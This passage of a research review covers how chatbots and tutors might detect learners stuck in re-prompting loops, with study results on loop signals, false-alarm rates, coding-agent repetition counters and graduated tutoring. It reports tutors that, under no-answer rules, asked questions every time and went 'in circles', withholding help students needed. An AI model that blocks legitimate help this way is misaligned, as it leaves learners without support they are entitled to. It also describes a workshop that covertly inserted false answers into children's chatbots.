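Ozturk and colleagues used deliberate errors with younger learners, in workshops for 115 students from second grade to high school. Students designed their own chatbots by writing a purpose, a personality and rules, then tested them. A separate model rated these instructions for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any rating was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to include a false statement while sounding just as fluent. The interface didn't reveal this, and students couldn't turn it off. The false answers stopped once the instructions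 were good enough.

In surveys before and after the workshops, middle and high school students reported better understanding of AI, more awareness of false answers and more confidence in building trustworthy chatbots. The youngest children, who made up two thirds of the participants, didn't take the surveys. There was no control group, and the surveys didn't test whether students could spot a false answer. Some students who had learned about false answers still set their chatbots to sound highly confident.

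Linking errors to vague instructions gives students a reason to improve what they write, but it may also teach them that clear wording prevents errors. Outside the workshop, a clear request can still get a wrong answer. After a run of false answers, one middle school student added a rule that the chatbot should always double-check its information, and reported that this "helped a lot". The rule may have worked, or it may only have raised the rating of the instructions enough to switch the false answers off. A child who learns that better wording is the fix could later keep rewording a request that was already clear.

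## What a model can do when the user is stuck

Many novices can't find the fault in a wrong answer, and few ask another person for help, so the model may have to interrupt the unproductive re-prompting. It would have to detect that the user is stuck and then respond in a way that helps. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) treats these as separate design questions, namely when to offer help and what help to offer.

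A system can do well at deciding when to step in but badly at getting a useful response. In *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (2026), a system decided whether learners' comments on their robot designs needed a follow-up question. It identified 23 of the 35 comments that needed one and wrongly followed up on only one of the other 56. But 15 of its prompts drew no further detail, and it kept repeating questions to learners who showed signs of losing interest.

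### Signals of a loop

Software that follows a conversation could look for several signs of a loop, all of which can mislead:

| Signal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| The same test result returns | The student may have added one of two missing clues |
| The prompts are nearly identical | The student may be checking whether a failure was due to chance |
| The latest prompt adds no information | Someone has to know what the task requires, or judge what counts as new |
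| The same error message returns | A run of different errors can hide a lack of progress |
| The user expresses frustration | Many stuck users don't, and some frustrated users aren't stuck |

Of the signs that a user is stuck, similar wording between prompts is the easiest to measure and probably the least reliable. Researchers who label conversations don't agree on what it means. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) has a category for users who repeat or rephrase a concern, but one of its examples is a user explaining that "house" meant apartments, which is new information. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) has a stricter category for attempts that give the model no new information. Its examples include a user who repeated a request and added only the word "Best", and another who asked for 20 more summer camp ideas and may have liked the first ones. In *Your Students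 Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026), rephrasing can count as a way around a tutor's hints, so a student who rewords a question may be doing it deliberately.

Frustration is hard to detect from text. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) tested detection methods on 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. About 18% of the messages followed such an answer. On a scale where random guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection scores 100%, the best method scored 33.2% and GPT-5.1 scored about 26%. One method improved from 20.0% to 32.8% when it also had the user's previous message, so a change in how someone writes may reveal more than a single message. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) lists possible causes of dissatisfaction other than a bad prompt, including unrealistic expectations and safety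 refusals.

The best trigger is probably at least two re-prompts with no new information and no change in the result. A new clue would then keep the alert from firing even if the result stayed the same. This trigger comes close to the definition of a loop, except that it can't account for what the student has understood.

### Repetition counters in coding agents

Coding agents can also get stuck, and some developers use a simple counter of repeated commands to interrupt them. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such counter. After five identical commands in a row, the software reminds the agent to change its approach, and after eight identical failing commands, it ends the run. The counter was on in every condition of the experiment, so the results don't show how much it helps.

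Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, found problems with simple rules of this kind. In a pilot with 30 bug-fixing tasks, they sent a reminder after two identical commands. Without reminders, one model repeated a command three times and moved on by itself each time, so they raised the threshold to three. Comparing only tool names also failed to distinguish a loop from sensible repetition, such as alternating between editing and testing. Reminders after ordinary errors could also do harm. One agent that lacked a testing package installed it when it got no reminders, but with reminders it first tried to write code that didn't need the package.

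The main experiment used a more selective system on 90 tasks. In longer detours, agents made a real change of approach after 62% to 91% of the justified interventions, depending on the setting. Short reminders had the highest overall rate, ahead of more elaborate advice. But the agents fixed about as many bugs as they did without help, so leaving a loop didn't necessarily lead to a solution.

Such counters transfer only partly to people. A counter that looks for exact matches would have missed S23, the student who never fixed the grocery bill, because S23 worded every prompt differently. An agent's software also records every command and test result, whereas a chatbot receives only what the user pastes in. And software can end an agent's run, but it can't stop a person from opening another chat. The practice of waiting for several repetitions and then giving a short reminder does carry over.

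### How often an alert would be right

Even a fairly accurate detector raises many false alarms if most users aren't stuck. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sessions contain a loop, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It misses 40 loops and raises 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so a third of its alerts are wrong.

In general, if a share *p* of sessions contain loops, and the detector catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are right is

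sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The table adds a rarer problem and a stricter detector, which catches 60% of loops and wrongly flags 2% of other sessions.

| Loops in 1,000 sessions | Detector | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share correct | Loops missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Original | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 |
| 200 | Stricter | 120 | 16 | 88% | 80 |
| 50 | Original | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| 50 | Stricter | 30 | 19 | 61% | 20 |

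With only 50 loops, most of the original detector's alerts are wrong. A system tuned on hard exercises, where many students get stuck, could therefore become a nuisance on easy ones.

False alarms also add up when a system checks after every message. If each check independently has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a session with ten checks has an 18% chance of at least one.

### What a false alarm costs

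If a model interrupts a learner who isn't stuck, the learner loses time and concentration, and may drop an approach that was about to work. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites research showing that interruptions do less harm between tasks than during them. It also describes an experiment in which a coding assistant that offered unrequested help made people more productive, but they preferred it only when its interruptions were limited and spaced out. The students in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) were open to unrequested help but also expected it to interrupt them. They wanted help that left the thinking to them, and didn't equate good help with fast help.

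How much harm a false alert does depends on the response. If the system asks a short question, it might save a stuck learner ten minutes and take one minute from a learner who was doing fine. With 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, that would save 1,600 minutes and waste 80. If the system gives the full solution, the 80 learners who were doing fine lose the chance to solve the exercise themselves. A system should therefore start with responses that do little harm when the alert is wrong.

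### Asking, admitting failure and starting again

A question about something the user can observe takes little effort to answer. For the grocery bill, the model could ask for the test's expected total and the total the program returned. Comparing the two would point to the missing rounding.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) suggests how much such information helps. In the experiment, a model inserted errors into answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it removed every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often they fixed the error.

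| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A novice can usually say only that the answer is wrong. That feedback alone raised the larger model's score by three points and the smaller one's by ten. If the model asks a good question, the user's reply might add enough detail to bring the gain closer to the one in the next row. But a model wrote the feedback in this experiment, and no user had to answer a question, so the gain in real conversations could be smaller.

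Asking the user several questions at once can be worse than asking one. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 conversations between users and 35 chatbots set up by college teachers. In 21% of the conversations, the chatbot asked several questions in one message and the user answered at most one.

Once the same result has come back several times, the model can admit that its approach has failed. Pointing out that three versions have all returned 15.4401, so changing the wording hasn't fixed the error, would help more than apologizing and guessing again. It would give the student a reason to stop looking for synonyms. The closest evidence that this might work comes from the short reminders for coding agents, which changed the agents' behavior more than the number of bugs they fixed.

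A fresh start helps only if the user has already supplied the necessary details, so the model should first ask for any that are missing. It could then draft the new request, leaving out its earlier assumptions and failed code, and let the user correct the draft. A system could also try the new request in the background and interrupt the user only if the result differed. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* notes, though, that some prompts are too vague for anyone to do more than guess what the user needs.

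### A tutor that gives more help after each failure

Two studies from September 2026 examined graduated assistance, meaning help that changes in kind or grows more direct the longer a learner stays stuck. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tutor that gives this help on one decision at a time, such as whether a program that calculates bus fares should apply a surcharge before or after a discount.

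The tutor starts by naming the decision and pointing to where to find the answer. If that doesn't help, it asks again with a specific hint. Next it works through a smaller problem of the same kind and asks the learner to apply the idea. If the learner is still stuck, the tutor makes that one decision, explains it and continues. Whenever the learner uses the help, the tutor goes back to the lightest kind.

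Hou and colleagues compared this tutor with an unrestricted assistant and with a tutor that only asked questions unless the learner gave up or stayed stuck for a long time. All three used Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of 131 adults completed three short Python tasks, one with each tutor, with the tutors in random order. Ratings are on a five-point scale, and the other figures are averages or shares per task.

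| | Unrestricted | Questions only | Graduated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Effort | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Understanding of own solution | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.66 |
| Messages from the learner | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Tutor put its own work in the workspace | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Complete programs written in the chat | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

Learners found the graduated tutor significantly less frustrating than the question-only tutor and more frustrating than the unrestricted one. At the end, however, they named the graduated and question-only tutors equally often as the most frustrating. They put in about as much effort with the graduated tutor as with the question-only one and rated their understanding higher, but nobody tested whether those ratings were accurate.

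Hou and colleagues report that the graduated tutor gave the full answer in 6% of sessions, compared with 16% for the question-only tutor and 60% for the unrestricted assistant. The 60% counts every session in which the assistant produced a complete program, while the other two figures count only sessions in which an emergency rule released the answer, such as when the learner gave up, so they aren't directly comparable. The graduated tutor wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the unrestricted assistant did, but it first asked learners to settle the decisions the program depended on.

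Because the order was random, the experiment supports causal conclusions about how the three tutors affected frustration, effort and the help learners received. But the analysis leaves out 31 of the 162 people who started. Most of those 31 completed no task, so the analysis provides little evidence about learners who quit. The experiment also can't show whether anyone learned more, because it included no later test without the tutor.

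A system might also recognise progress by checking whether the learner's message concerns the decision at hand. The researchers examined 515 occasions in the logs when the tutor reduced its help after judging that it had worked. If the learner's last message concerned the decision in question, the tutor later had to settle 29% of the decisions still open, compared with 40% if the message concerned something else. Long messages were no more reliable than short ones, so a detector shouldn't treat length as proof of progress. This part of the study is observational.

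### Which moves preceded recovery in a chemistry course

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026), the other study, shows what happened when a tutor's help kept failing. It analysed 1,260 sessions from a first-year chemistry course at a US university. The tutor, which ran on GPT-4o, used a fixed sequence of questions to help students plan their solutions and was instructed not to solve the problem for them.

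The researchers counted a student as stuck if a message contained an error, expressed doubt or asked for help, and as recovered if the next message was completely correct. They found 6,630 stuck messages. Students recovered after 39.7% of first stuck messages, 26.2% of those third in a row and 18.8% of those sixth or later in a row.

What worked best also changed. The table shows the predicted difference in recovery, in percentage points, when the tutor's reply included each move.

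| Tutor's move | First stuck message | Fourth in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted question | +20 | +3 |
| Follow-up question | +15 | +3 |
| Addressing the student's error | +5 | +12 |
| Direct answer | about −3 | about −2 |

After one scripted question failed, students recovered 28.1% of the time if the tutor asked another scripted question next and 39.8% of the time if it addressed their error. The higher figure comes from only 88 cases. By a rough calculation, the gap is barely larger than chance would usually produce, and that calculation does not account for several cases coming from the same student.

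These results are correlational. Students still stuck at the fourth message are harder to help than those stuck at the first, just as programs still broken after several repair attempts are harder to fix. The tutor's moves also depended on what students wrote. It could address an error only if the student had revealed one, and a student who gives a wrong answer may be closer to the right one than a student who writes "idk". The researchers adjusted for the type of difficulty and the stage of the problem, but not for what each student knew. Correcting an error may also give away enough that the student gets the next message right without learning much. The finding for direct answers may be misleading too, since a student who has just received the answer can reply with thanks, which doesn't count as recovery.

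### Loops that the tutor creates

The chemistry logs also show students stuck in the tutor's routine. About 20% of sessions ended before the student had begun to carry out the plan. In these, 60% of the messages about strategy led back to questions about basic concepts, compared with 18% in sessions that got further. The tutor controlled the sequence, so it kept asking for concepts that the students couldn't supply.

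A simple ban on giving answers can encourage this. Ahtisham and colleagues gave 150 of the stuck messages to GPT-5.6, once with an instruction to act as a tutor and once with an added instruction to guide the student instead of giving the answer. The basic version answered directly half the time. The restricted version asked a follow-up question every time and never gave even a partial answer. No students saw these replies, so the test doesn't show how the added instruction affects learning.

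Students notice when a tutor only asks questions. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned students in a first Python course to one of four assistants and analysed results from 132 students. Two assistants were Socratic, meaning they taught only by asking questions. The other two gave short, direct explanations without complete solutions. One assistant of each kind had access to the task and the student's code, and the other had only the conversation.

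Students sent 11.1 messages per problem to the Socratic assistant that couldn't see the code, and between 4.1 and 5.1 to the others. The Socratic assistant that could see the code got the lowest rating for helping students finish, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the rest. Both differences were statistically significant. Missing context can't explain the low rating, because this assistant had all the context.

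Twenty of the 132 students also used another chatbot. Seventeen of the 20 complained of inadequate guidance, and four said that the assistant went in circles. One described "circle reasoning", in which the assistant kept answering questions with more questions. Students with the Socratic assistant that had full context were the most likely to use another chatbot (23%, against 9% to 15% for the others). They were also the least likely to be able to fully explain a bug afterwards (48%), while students with the direct assistant that had the same context were the most likely (67%). Both differences could be due to chance. The study also excluded students who never used their assistant, which weakens the comparison between the randomly assigned groups.

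Better instructions can reduce such loops. Liu and colleagues added instructions to ten teacher-made chatbots, including a rule to ask for one thing at a time, and randomly assigned 200 college students to the original or revised versions. Repetition loops fell from 17.8% of conversations to 2.8%, but the share in which the chatbot gave the answer too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. Instructions that keep a tutor from asking too much may also make it give away too much. The students were playing a role, a language model labelled the conversations, and nobody measured learning.

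### Productive and futile struggle

Whether a tutor should step in depends partly on whether the struggle is teaching the student anything. Several findings support holding back. Ahtisham and colleagues cite research on human tutoring in which explanations worked best after a student had got stuck. They also cite a high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse once they had to work without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Eastwood and colleagues describe a trial in which slower, Socratic conversations led to larger learning gains, especially for students who knew less beforehand.

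On the other hand, Hou and colleagues cite research showing that confusion helps learning only when the student resolves it. Attempting a problem before any teaching can help, but only if someone then connects the attempts to the correct idea. Withholding help also fails when students go elsewhere for it. In one study they cite, half of 885 students turned off an assistant's restrictions when they had the option. In another, a Socratic tutor was less popular than direct help, and students learned no more from it.

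These findings are more compatible than they seem. The evidence for struggle mostly comes from comparing some effort with none, and the evidence against it from students whose effort had stopped helping them. Both are consistent with a tutor that starts with a question and gives more direct help if the question fails, but they don't show when to switch. To find out, researchers would have to randomly vary the number of failed attempts before the tutor gives more direct help, then test students later without help.

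The case for letting a student struggle is weaker when the student is rewording a prompt. A student who replaces "for every" with "go through" for the fourth time isn't practising rounding or debugging. The model can step in with little loss of learning, as long as it points out the fault and leaves the correction to the student.

### Handing over to a person

Students rarely seek human help on their own, so a system could offer to get it for them. *ClassAid* (2026) describes a classroom system in which a model decides whether an instructor should step in. The model recommends stepping in immediately if a student asks for help or has made no progress for more than a minute. Otherwise, it calculates a score in which errors count for 40% and the student's level, confidence and understanding for 30%, and recommends stepping in if the score exceeds 0.5.

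A minute is a short time to read unfamiliar code, and false alarms waste teachers' time. If every alert in the earlier example went to a teacher and took five minutes, the 240 alerts would take 20 hours, including more than six hours on students who weren't stuck. Referring a student to a teacher therefore makes more sense after responses that take less of a teacher's time have failed, unless the student asks for a teacher.

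A summary from the model could save the teacher time. It should include the original task, the latest code, the failed tests and what the student has already tried. It should label the model's explanation of the fault as a guess, since that explanation may be the mistake that kept the student stuck. The student should be able to correct the summary before it goes to the teacher. Whether summaries like this lead to faster or better help is untested.

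### When the model doesn't know it is wrong

The Python tutor checked students' programs against test cases, and the chemistry tutor had reference answers to its scripted questions. An ordinary chatbot usually has neither, so it may offer its full solution as a way out of the loop without detecting that the solution is wrong.

Asking a model to check its own answer helps with many errors, but least with those it can't find alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed an error only after receiving feedback, and showed a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the corrected answer and the one that was still wrong. It preferred the corrected answer in only 55% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations. It may have rated the two answers equally in some of the remaining cases, and the labels for the real conversations were much less reliable.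 Still, a model's judgment that its new answer is better is weak evidence that the error is fixed.

The planted errors were probably easier for a model to find than its own. Gemini 3 Flash had inserted them into another model's answers, so it already had the information needed to recognise them. A model that is wrong about the subject may repeat its mistake each time it checks.

Even when a model doesn't know what is wrong, it can treat repeated failure as evidence that another small correction is unlikely to work. In the earlier calculation about when to ask a person, the student's confidence that rewording can work should fall from 80% to 46% after three failures and 16% after six. A model could apply the same reasoning to its own attempts, stop offering small corrections and look for something outside the conversation to check its answer against, such as a test, the original assignment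 or a worked example from the textbook.

The model shouldn't assume that every complaint means its answer was wrong. A student who believes that zero is negative will reject a program that correctly treats it as non-negative, and a model that gives in will replace that program with a wrong one. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, the feedback was meant to describe a real fault, so the experiment doesn't measure how often mistaken feedback would make a good answer worse. The model should ask why the student thinks the answer is wrong. If neither of them can check the answer, the model should say so and suggest asking someone who knows the subject.

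None of this helps if the user never objects. If the power systems student who made the same mistake as the model had been working alone with a chatbot, the student would not have complained or prompted again, so there would have been no loop to detect.
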